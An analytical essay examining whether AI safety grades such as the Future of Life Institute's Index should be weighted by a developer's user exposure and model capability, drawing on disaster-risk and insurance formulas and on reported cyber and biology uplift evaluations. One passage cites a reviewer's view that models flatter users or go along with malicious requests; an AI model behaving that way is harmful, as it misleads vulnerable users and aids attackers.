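# Weighting an AI developer's safety practices by its capability and deployment scale

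## What AI safety grades measure

Several organisations grade AI companies on how well their safety practices meet a fixed standard, which is the same whether a company serves half the world or a few thousand customers. A critic could argue that grades should also account for size, because the harm a company's systems cause depends on how capable they are and how widely people use them, as well as on how careful the company is.

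AI safety grades mostly cover frontier developers, which are companies whose capability level, meaning what their best models can do, is at or near the highest available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The frontier advances as better models are released, so a company can fall behind it without its own models getting worse.

Safety practices are whatever a developer does to keep its models from causing harm. Before releasing a model, it may test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. It may also train the model to refuse harmful requests, guard the model files against theft, or protect employees who raise concerns. Some developers describe part of this in a public document called a frontier safety policy or safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that these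 documents lay out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and which security measures, deployment safeguards and accountability practices it will use against them. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since, but only twelve have published one.

### How the AI Safety Index works

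The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth since late 2024 and the most recent.

The institute's staff first collected evidence about each company from technical reports on models, policy documents, scores on standard safety tests and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Collection stopped on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect later events.

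The staff then sort the evidence under 37 indicators, each covering one practice or one kind of record, and group the indicators into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests of a company's current flagship model by its own staff and by outsiders. Current Harms (nine) covers safety benchmarks, user privacy, reported incidents and military work. Safety Frameworks (four) covers the policies described above, and Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing (ten) covers openness and a company's stance on regulation.

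Seven outside experts assign the grades, including Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise, so some domains have fewer than seven graders. The criteria within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may treat independent audits as decisive for Risk Assessment while another cares most about how hard the company tried to get its model to show dangerous abilities.

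The institute turns the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, B+ is 3.3 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the domain scores:

overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

Averaging by domain gives the indicators implicit weights that nobody chose. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would count for one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for one sixtieth. These figures are rough because reviewers can weight indicators unevenly.

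| Company | Overall score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
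| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades seem to be rounded down from the numerical scores. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the scorecard shows a C, although the text of the results section gives a C+. Anthropic misses a B- (2.7) by 0.04, and xAI misses a D- (0.7) by 0.05. The scores are therefore a better guide than the letters, though not to the second decimal place. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, and the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud probably means nothing. The widest gap between neighbours in the table is the 0.69 drop from Google DeepMind to Meta.

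### Where a company's size enters

The institute mainly chooses to grade companies that have released the most capable models available, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. For the Summer 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April 2026 rankings of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing in new models. The institute also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

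Once a company is included in the assessment, its size is not meant to affect its grade. The Future of Life Institute adopted absolute performance levels for the reviewers' grading scales to keep expectations the same "regardless of company size or geography". None of the 37 indicators measures a company's number of users, its computing power or how capable its models are.

A few indicators relate to capability or deployment scale without measuring either. Dangerous Capability Evaluations is the easiest to misread because its evidence includes findings about what models can do. OpenAI, for example, treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability. But the indicator gives credit for running the tests and reporting them properly, and a company does not lose credit for finding an alarming ability. Another indicator assesses whether a provider prevents customers from removing a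 model's refusals through fine-tuning. This relates to how a company releases its models, since a developer cannot enforce such protection on open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and modify.

Military Use of AI covers how much a company supplies armed forces and the policies that govern that work. Major Safety Incidents and Response covers publicly reported harms and how the company dealt with them. Both indicators are new in this edition. Company size probably affects the grades through the incidents indicator. Reviewers cited lawsuits over self-harm and wrongful death against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A company with very many users will face more such cases than an equally careful company with few, and the indicator makes no adjustment for the number of users. It is one of nine indicators in its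 domain, so its effect on an overall score is likely small.

Small or secretive companies face a different difficulty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report, and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It leaves out some important precautions, such as spending on security for model files, because companies rarely disclose them. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. A careful company that disclosed little would do badly on this Index, and readers could not tell it from a careless one by its grades alone.

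The institute also warns that its Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, and so likely understates real harm. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Much of the harm it misses may well come from widely used systems, since the institute's examples include psychosis associated with AI use and effects on schooling.

### Objections from below the frontier

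Mistral, the French company in last place, rejected the exercise. It told the news agency AFP, whose story eNCA carried as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting a response. (The same story puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. In the Index itself they are the other way round.)

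Releasing open models explains only part of Mistral's result. It directly affects the fine-tuning indicator, and perhaps a few others that depend on a company being able to monitor how people use its models. But the Index recommended that Mistral publish a safety framework, engage seriously with existential risk and improve its weak benchmark results, all of which a developer can do while releasing open models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both earned a C- for Current Harms, which Mistral failed.

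A company in Mistral's position could more reasonably complain that a checklist written for frontier models requires precautions that weaker models do not need. This objection came up over an earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which scored several developers against a list of actions they should take. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) presented it as a one-man, unfunded project. In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected to the deployment criteria, which covered whether a developer currently had particular countermeasures, such as identity checks on customers. A developer cannot impose those checks consistently once it has released a model's weights, and the commenter argued that such measures are not worth the burden for models that pose little risk.

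Stein-Perlman largely agreed. He accepted that a developer should also earn the points by showing it was prepared to adopt a measure once its models reached a stated level of capability or risk, provided that level was not too high. He also conceded that the deployment criteria mostly do not work for developers that are not at the frontier. He had not fixed the wording because he thought the change would not affect any company's score.

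A fixed list of precautions assumes a certain capability level, and applying it to everyone treats every developer as though it had reached that level. The Index does this to some extent. Its indicator on existential safety strategy is about companies developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, so a company with more modest aims would have little to submit under it. This does not excuse Mistral, whose leaders have repeatedly played down the risks of frontier AI, according to the reviewers. But a low grade can reflect both negligence and distance from the frontier, and readers cannot tell from the grade how much each contributed.

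Stein-Perlman later rebuilt his scorecard from scratch, and the version in Stein-Perlman (2025) covered seven companies. He remained uneasy about reducing the material to percentages, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought them much better than nothing. He saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only companies' safety frameworks. In its 2025 assessment, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Because the weights are set in advance, the scores are easier to reproduce than those of a panel with discretion. However, the scores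 measure what a company has committed to do, not whether it keeps those commitments, and the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause.

The three ratings also overlap. The Index takes the four headings of its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, along with underlying evidence, and it draws on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. The Index's reviewers do their own scoring, but agreement among the three ratings is still weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate material.

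### Responsible conduct and danger

In its summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute describes the 37 items as "indicators of responsible conduct". The Index's stated purpose is to make companies' practices visible and comparable, and so create reputational pressure for higher standards. Grading companies without regard to size suits that purpose rather well, because a company can raise its grade by behaving better but not by citing its small size.

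Readers often want to know which company is the most dangerous, which is not what the grades measure. The journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, took Anthropic's first place to mean that it was the safest AI company in the world, and contrasted this with reports linking its technology to a strike on a school in Iran. The trade publication eWeek was more careful, cautioning in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The Future of Life Institute's own wording adds to the confusion, since it reports that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", where "safety" could mean either the company's conduct or the harm its products are likely to do.

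The institute's introduction to the Index shows that a developer can have a high safety grade and still make a model that could do serious harm. Its leading example of a system that crossed a worrying line in 2026 is Mythos, made by Anthropic, the developer at the top of the table. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Mistral is at the bottom, and the grading sheets contain no biological, chemical or cyber evaluations of its flagship model. Mistral's failing grade for Risk Assessment reflects that missing work and doesn't measure what the model could do if misused.

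## The argument: practice quality multiplied by exposure

The critic's case for taking size into account rests on three premises:

1. The expected harm from a developer's systems equals its exposure multiplied by its leak rate.
2. Safety practices change the leak rate.
3. Developers differ more in exposure than in leak rate.

The critic concludes that a ranking by safety practice need not match a ranking by risk contributed.

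Exposure is the amount of activity through which harm can occur, counted in a unit that fits the harm, such as users or hours of work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The leak rate is the expected harm that gets past a developer's precautions per unit of exposure, so better practice lowers it. Exposure multiplied by the leak rate is the risk contributed, which is the total expected harm through that developer's systems.

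A developer with safer practices can still contribute more total harm, as some invented figures show. Developer A is careful and has 1 billion users. Each year it lets through 2 serious harms per million users, or 2,000 in total. Developer B is careless and lets through 20 per million, but it has only 10 million users, so its total is 200. An individual user is safer with A, even though A contributes ten times as much harm overall. Someone choosing a chatbot should therefore compare the rates, while a health ministry trying to find out where most of the injuries come from should compare the totals.

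In general, A contributes more than B when

exposure of A × leak rate of A > exposure of B × leak rate of B

Dividing both sides by B's exposure and A's leak rate gives the condition for a rank reversal, where the developer with the better grade contributes more risk:

exposure of A / exposure of B > leak rate of B / leak rate of A

In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 10. A would have to shrink to 100 million users for its total to match B's. Because the condition contains only ratios, we can apply it without knowing how many harms either company causes per user. We still need to know how many times worse B is than A, which a letter grade doesn't show.

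### Disaster research and insurance

The formula is much older than its use for AI. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought scientists and planners to Geneva, partly to agree on terms. According to UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979), the office's studies used "vulnerability" for the product of hazard and damage probability. E. M. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO, who worked on earthquakes, used "risk" for the product of hazard, vulnerability and value.

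The meeting proposed a common set of definitions. Hazard is the probability that a damaging event strikes an area within a given period. Vulnerability is the degree of loss the event causes, from 0 for no damage to 1 for total loss. The elements at risk are the people, buildings and activities in the area. Hazard and vulnerability together give the specific risk, and multiplying that by the elements at risk gives the expected losses.

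Multiplying by exposure commonly reverses a ranking based on practice quality alone. Suppose a town has 10,000 badly built houses and a city has 100,000 well-built ones, and each faces a 1% yearly chance of an earthquake that would destroy 20% of the town's houses or 5% of the city's. On average, the town would lose 20 houses a year and the city 50, even though the city's houses are better built.

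Later United Nations definitions keep the same factors but do not specify that they are multiplied. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as "a function of" hazard, exposure and vulnerability. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) adds capacity and notes that many of the losses are hard to quantify.

Insurance is a closer match for AI companies than earthquake risk is, because the insured party carries out the activity that causes the harm, as when an employer runs the factory where workers get hurt. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), a professional body for actuaries, defines claim frequency as the number of claims divided by the number of exposure units, multiplied by a convenient scale factor. "Two harms per million users" has the same form, with a million as the scale factor.

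Claim frequency doesn't account for how severe each claim is. The standard measure that does is the pure premium, which *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) defines as total losses divided by total exposures, and which equals frequency times severity. The pure premium is the insurance counterpart of the leak rate.

Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, calculates expected losses by multiplying the number of exposure units by the loss cost per unit. Insurers measure exposure by payroll for workplace injuries, car-months for motor cover, and occupied beds and outpatient visits for hospitals.

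Insurers also adjust the rate for how carefully a business operates. Bouska describes schedule rating, in which an insurer raises or lowers the rate based on factors such as the upkeep of the premises and the attitude of management. An AI safety grade would fit well here because it is an outsider's judgement of management, and it would change the rate but not the number of exposure units. Insurers can make a separate adjustment for the business's own claims record.

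Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the disaster formula to AI as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. They wrote for researchers who wanted to explain how their work makes AI safer, and did not use the formula to compare companies. They call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", but the critic's argument depends on actual multiplication.

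An extended version of their formula divides the result by the ability to cope with an accident. They note that this ability may be zero once people lose control of a powerful AI system, which makes the risk infinite. That may fairly convey how serious such an event would be, but it can't be used to rank companies, because every company with any chance of causing the event would have the same infinite risk.

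### Does harm grow in proportion to use?

For one developer at one size, harm equals exposure times leak rate by definition, because the leak rate is harm divided by exposure. The premise becomes an empirical claim when someone uses the same leak rate to predict harm at another size.

Insurers face the same issue when they choose a unit of exposure. Bouska says losses should rise in proportion to the number of units, so that an insurer can charge the same rate per unit for one unit or fifty. Two doctors in the same specialty and area cost twice as much to insure as one. But a driver who is twice as old as another does not usually cost twice as much, so insurers use age to classify drivers instead of counting it as exposure.

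The number of users is a fairly good measure of exposure for harms to individual users, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves. If a company doubles its users and attracts the same mix of people, the number of cases should roughly double. A model with twice the score on a capability test is not twice as harmful, so capability belongs in the rate of harm, just as a driver's age belongs in the accident rate.

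Even a good unit only approximates the real exposure. Bouska's example is a car, which has almost no chance of a collision when parked in a locked garage and a high chance on a crowded road with a drunk driver, yet insurers charge by the car-month. A month of chatbot use is just as loose a measure, because one user may want recipes while another is in a mental health crisis. A company that attracts many vulnerable users would have a higher leak rate than a rival selling to accountants, even with identical precautions.

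Bouska also cites advice that an exposure unit should be hard for the insured to manipulate. User numbers that companies choose to announce do not meet this standard well.

Insurers sometimes depart from the proportional rule. A household with two cars often gets a discount because it drives each car less. Similarly, one person with accounts on three AI services probably isn't three times as exposed as someone with one, so adding up accounts would overstate total exposure.

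A developer can also cause several kinds of harm, each with its own unit and leak rate. The theoretical note attached to the UNDRO report handles a similar problem for earthquakes and storms of different strengths. It multiplies the probability of each strength by the damage expected at that strength, then adds the results. The note then simplifies this method because the available data could not support it.

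For AI, this would mean doing the multiplication separately for each harm and adding the totals only where a common measure exists. The experts in Geneva generally wanted separate information on each type of disaster, even where a combined map also existed. The same approach makes sense for AI because one company may be the largest source of self-harm cases and a minor source of cyberattacks, so a claimed rank reversal should name the harm. Some harms don't scale with use at all, for instance when the damage depends on whether a single attacker finds one weak system anywhere.

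### Do safety practices set the leak rate?

It helps to split the leak rate into two parts:

leak rate = harm per unit without precautions × share of that harm that gets through

The share runs from 0 to 1, as vulnerability does in the UNDRO definitions. Safety practices mostly affect the share. The harm that would occur without precautions depends on what the model can do and who uses it.

In the invented example, A's model might cause 50 harms per million users with no precautions, and A stops 96% of them, leaving 2. B's weaker model might cause 25, and B stops 20%, leaving 20. B lets through a share of harm twenty times larger than A does, but its leak rate is only ten times higher because its model would cause half as many harms without precautions. A careful developer with a powerful enough model could even have a higher leak rate than a careless developer with a weak one, and would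 then contribute more risk with the same number of users.

It is reasonable to assume that safety practices affect harm per user, because precautions such as blocking dangerous requests exist to reduce it. But a safety grade also covers conduct that has no direct effect on harm per user. The Index, for example, gives credit for reporting to the G7's voluntary scheme on AI and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. Such conduct may still reduce risk over time by shaping laws and norms.

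A company's written policies can also differ from what it does. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They also found that xAI's framework sets danger thresholds but has no procedure connecting a breach to a release decision.

One reviewer questioned whether alignment, a leading safety technique that trains a model to act as its developers and users intend, prevents the harms that have already happened. The reviewer argued that in the largest of these, including psychosis, suicide and cyberattacks, alignment arguably works "too well", because the model flatters the user or goes along with a malicious request. If that is right, a developer could do more alignment work without lowering its leak rate for those harms.

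Safety practices probably lower leak rates overall, but nobody has measured by how much for the companies in the Index. A better grade is decent evidence that a lower share gets through, but weaker evidence of a lower leak rate.

### Do developers differ more in exposure?

It is easy to believe that exposure varies widely, since some AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and others a few thousand. It is much harder to judge how much leak rates vary.

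Some of the Index's evidence suggests that the gap between developers' leak rates is small, at least for catastrophic harms. Reviewers worried that companies market their products as safer than alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. No company ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI system helps people carry out a dangerous task compared with people working without it, on the flagship model the Index assessed. A precaution that every developer neglects cannot create a gap between their leak rates.

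But leak rates could also differ enormously. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a measure called nines of reliability, which counts the nines in a success rate. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. The formula is

number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − success rate)

Raising the share of misuse attempts that a developer blocks from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures tenfold. If one developer blocks 99.9% of attempts and another blocks none, their leak rates differ by a factor of 1,000, which could match or exceed the difference in their exposure. The gap is much smaller when both do poorly. A developer that blocks a tenth of attempts has a leak rate only 1.8 times that of one that blocks half. The premise about exposure is therefore most plausible for harms that every developer prevents badly, and least plausible for harms that some developers prevent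 almost completely.

The premise could be true without producing many reversals. If the most careful developers were also the smallest, the two rankings would agree perfectly however much exposure varied. The critic's argument therefore requires some of the better-graded companies to be large.

As a rough calculation, suppose that exposure and leak rate are unrelated and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. If they vary equally, the developer with the lower leak rate contributes more risk in about one pair of developers in four. If exposure varies three times as much as leak rate, this happens in about two pairs in five. The proportion can exceed one half only if more careful developers also tend to be larger.

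The critic concludes only that the Index's ranking need not match the ranking by risk, and one reversed pair of companies would prove that. To claim that the Index gets the order of risk mostly wrong, the critic would need evidence about how much practice quality and exposure each vary across companies, and about whether the careful companies are the large ones.

### Turning grades into leak rates

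Multiplying a company's grade by its exposure isn't meaningful, because grades rank companies without measuring how much more harm one fails to prevent than another. The Future of Life Institute could assign different numbers to its letter grades, and as long as higher grades still got higher numbers, every reviewer's ranking would stay the same, but the products and ratios would change. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is about eight times Mistral's 0.33, but that doesn't mean Mistral fails to prevent eight times as much harm.

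Developers make a similar mistake in their own risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability into a risk score between 1 and 64, a range consistent with each rating running from 1 to 4. If observability is equal, a hazard rated 4 for likelihood and 1 for severity gets the same score as one rated 2 for both. But if each step up a scale stands for a tenfold increase, the first hazard's expected harm would be 1,000 times that of a hazard rated 1 for both, and the second's only 100 times, a tenfold difference between hazards with equal scores.

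A usable calculation has to state how grades convert into leak rates. One simple option is a straight line, where a score of 0 lets all the harm through and a score of 4.3, the top of the scale, lets none through:

share getting through = 1 − score / 4.3

This gives 0.38 for Anthropic and 0.92 for Mistral, a ratio of 2.4. If the two companies' models would do equal harm per user without precautions, Anthropic contributes more risk once its exposure is more than 2.4 times Mistral's.

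The other option is to treat each grade point as one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's nines, so every point cuts the leak rate tenfold. The two scores are 2.33 points apart and 10^2.33 is about 214, so Anthropic would now need about 214 times Mistral's exposure. The table also includes a middle case in which each grade point halves the leak rate.

| How grades convert into leak rates | Exposure Anthropic needs relative to OpenAI (2.28) | Relative to Meta (1.32) | Relative to Mistral (0.33) |
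|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 4.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Each grade point halves the leak rate | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Each grade point cuts the leak rate tenfold | 2.4 times | 22 times | 214 times |

The choice of conversion matters little for companies with similar grades, because a modest difference in size is enough to reverse their order under every conversion. It matters much more when comparing companies at the top and bottom of the Index. For example, whether Anthropic contributes more risk than Mistral could depend entirely on the conversion used.

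The overall score also averages domains that cover different harms. If each grade point is a tenfold step, the Current Harms grades (B- for Anthropic and F for Mistral) imply a leak ratio of about 500, while the Existential Safety grades (D+ and F) imply about 20. These figures are rough because an F covers a range of scores, but they suggest that the exposure needed for a reversal depends heavily on the harm.

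Some comparisons don't require converting grades into specific leak rates. If one developer has a better grade, a model that is no more dangerous, and less exposure, it contributes less risk under any rule that gives better grades lower leak rates. The comparison is harder when the better-graded company is larger or has the more capable model.

Counts of actual harm would be the best evidence for choosing a conversion. Researchers could divide each company's confirmed incidents by its number of users, then check how the rate changes as grades rise. Under the straight-line conversion, no company with an equally dangerous model could have a leak rate more than 2.6 times Anthropic's, because no score is below 0. One well-measured competitor with such a model and ten times Anthropic's rate would rule that conversion out.

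These counts are hard to get because companies would have to report incidents and users on the same basis. A careful company may also find and report more of its own failures, which would make it look worse. Researchers would also need to allow for differences in what the models can do and who uses them.

Testing avoids some of those problems. Researchers can send the same harmful requests to every company's product and count how many succeed, which gives the ratio between the companies' leak rates for that kind of request. These tests don't measure how often real users make such requests. The Index's safety benchmarks already work roughly this way.

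For rare catastrophes there may be no incidents to count, and any conversion would rest on expert judgement. The institute could at least ask its reviewers how many times more harm per user they would expect from one company than from another. This would produce the ratios that the weighting needs, though they would be uncertain.

Insurance practice suggests that converting grades into leak rates will matter less for the biggest companies. Bouska explains that insurers give more weight to a customer's own losses as the customer gets larger, and may price the very largest from their loss history alone. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should produce enough incidents of the common harms for researchers to estimate its leak rate directly. Researchers would still need grades for small companies and for harms that have not happened yet.

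### Holding back a release

One objection to this argument is that limiting exposure is itself a safety practice. A developer worried about a model can decide not to release it, or to release it to only a few customers. Treating exposure as separate from practice quality would then miss one of the strongest precautions available.

Anthropic limited exposure to Mythos in early April 2026 by releasing it to only a handful of trusted organisations because of its hacking abilities, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count lower exposure as a way to reduce risk, for example by building a chemical plant far from where people live.

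The objection is right that practices can change exposure as well as the leak rate. The multiplication still holds, because a developer's risk at a given time is its exposure times its leak rate, whatever determined each of them. A developer that withholds a model gets full credit through its lower exposure, while a grade that ignores exposure gives it no such credit. None of the Index's indicators is specifically about withholding a model, though one on risk treatment covers containment and deployment safeguards. If a future edition did reward restricted release, anyone multiplying its grades by exposure would have to remove that reward first to avoid counting the same precaution twice.

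Low exposure can have causes other than caution, however. Few people may want a company's product, or a government may limit its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. Low exposure reduces harm in all these cases, but only a company that chose it for safety reasons deserves credit for it.

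A restricted release can also lower the leak rate, because the developer chooses its users as well as limiting their number. Vetted security firms are less likely to misuse a model than the same number of strangers. An analyst who applied the leak rate from a restricted release to a public release would underestimate the public release's risk.

Precautions can also increase exposure. With better safeguards, a developer may release a model it would otherwise have withheld, or attract more customers. If new safeguards halve the leak rate and the company then triples its users, expected harm rises by half. The safeguards may still be worth having, since each user is safer and more people get the benefits. But the company's grade would rise along with the expected harm.

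## Capability level and compute share

A developer's capability level affects the risk it contributes through the leak rate, because the harm that its models would cause without precautions depends heavily on what they can do. With the leak rate split into its two parts, the product has three factors:

risk contributed = exposure × harm per unit without precautions × share that gets through

If a model can't do something dangerous, the capability factor for that harm is zero, so the whole product is zero no matter how many users the developer has or how careless it is. For example, a chatbot that can't write working attack code won't help anyone break into a hospital's network.

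Some harms need very little capability. A fairly weak chatbot can agree with a user's delusions, and a stronger one would not necessarily do more damage. Capability matters most for severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where an attacker gains little from a model that offers no knowledge beyond their own. These harms tend to have a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model first makes the harm feasible.

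### Evidence for thresholds

Simulated cyberattacks give the clearest evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, simulated a company's network and directed AI models to take it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the April 2026 results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

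Mythos Preview completed only 38% more steps on average, but an attacker who wants control of the network needs the last one. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of success at every step and that a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)³²

A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step would finish the attack about 3% of the time, compared with 19% at 95% and about half the time at 98%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that often works. Real attempts don't match these figures closely, because some steps are much harder than others and models tend to stall at them.

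AISI soon got access to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. A company's capability level can rise noticeably without a new product name, so a rating that checks only for new releases would miss some of the change.

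Neither simulated network had defenders trying to stop the attack, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones, which may have a separate, higher threshold. AISI also expects the models to do better with more tokens, so the thresholds depend partly on how much an attacker will spend.

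In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in the company's own framework. Such a designation is more useful for weighting than a benchmark score because it indicates whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own models, so outsiders can't compare companies simply by counting designations. The most cautious company might look the most dangerous because it would declare a threshold crossed soonest.

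In biology, the evidence that a threshold has been crossed is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

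Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so weighting these models by benchmark scores would probably have overstated how much they helped novices.

The trial doesn't rule out a real effect, however. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models could be approaching a threshold, or they may have been little use for the hardest steps. The researchers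 warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

### Why capability scores can't be multiplied

A rating that covers many companies needs a measure of capability that exists for all of them. The obvious candidates are indices that summarise benchmark results, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the best known. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds it from 41 benchmarks and gives models higher scores for doing well on the harder ones.

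Epoch AI set its capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the gaps between models would be the same, but a model that now scores 160 would score 60, and the ratio of its score to GPT-5's would rise from 1.07 to 1.2. Because the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice, a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is 1.07 times as dangerous as one scoring 150, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

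The table gives scores for seven companies from late May 2026, drawn from Epoch AI's data on open and closed models.

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
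| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 2026 | 150.2 | 147.0 to 159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |

The ranges of the top four companies overlap so much that their order is uncertain. xAI's score is for a much older model than the other scores are, so it probably understates the company's position. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones. Mistral releases open models, so its score is probably about 151 or lower, unless it has a much stronger closed model. This estimate is rougher than those for the other companies.

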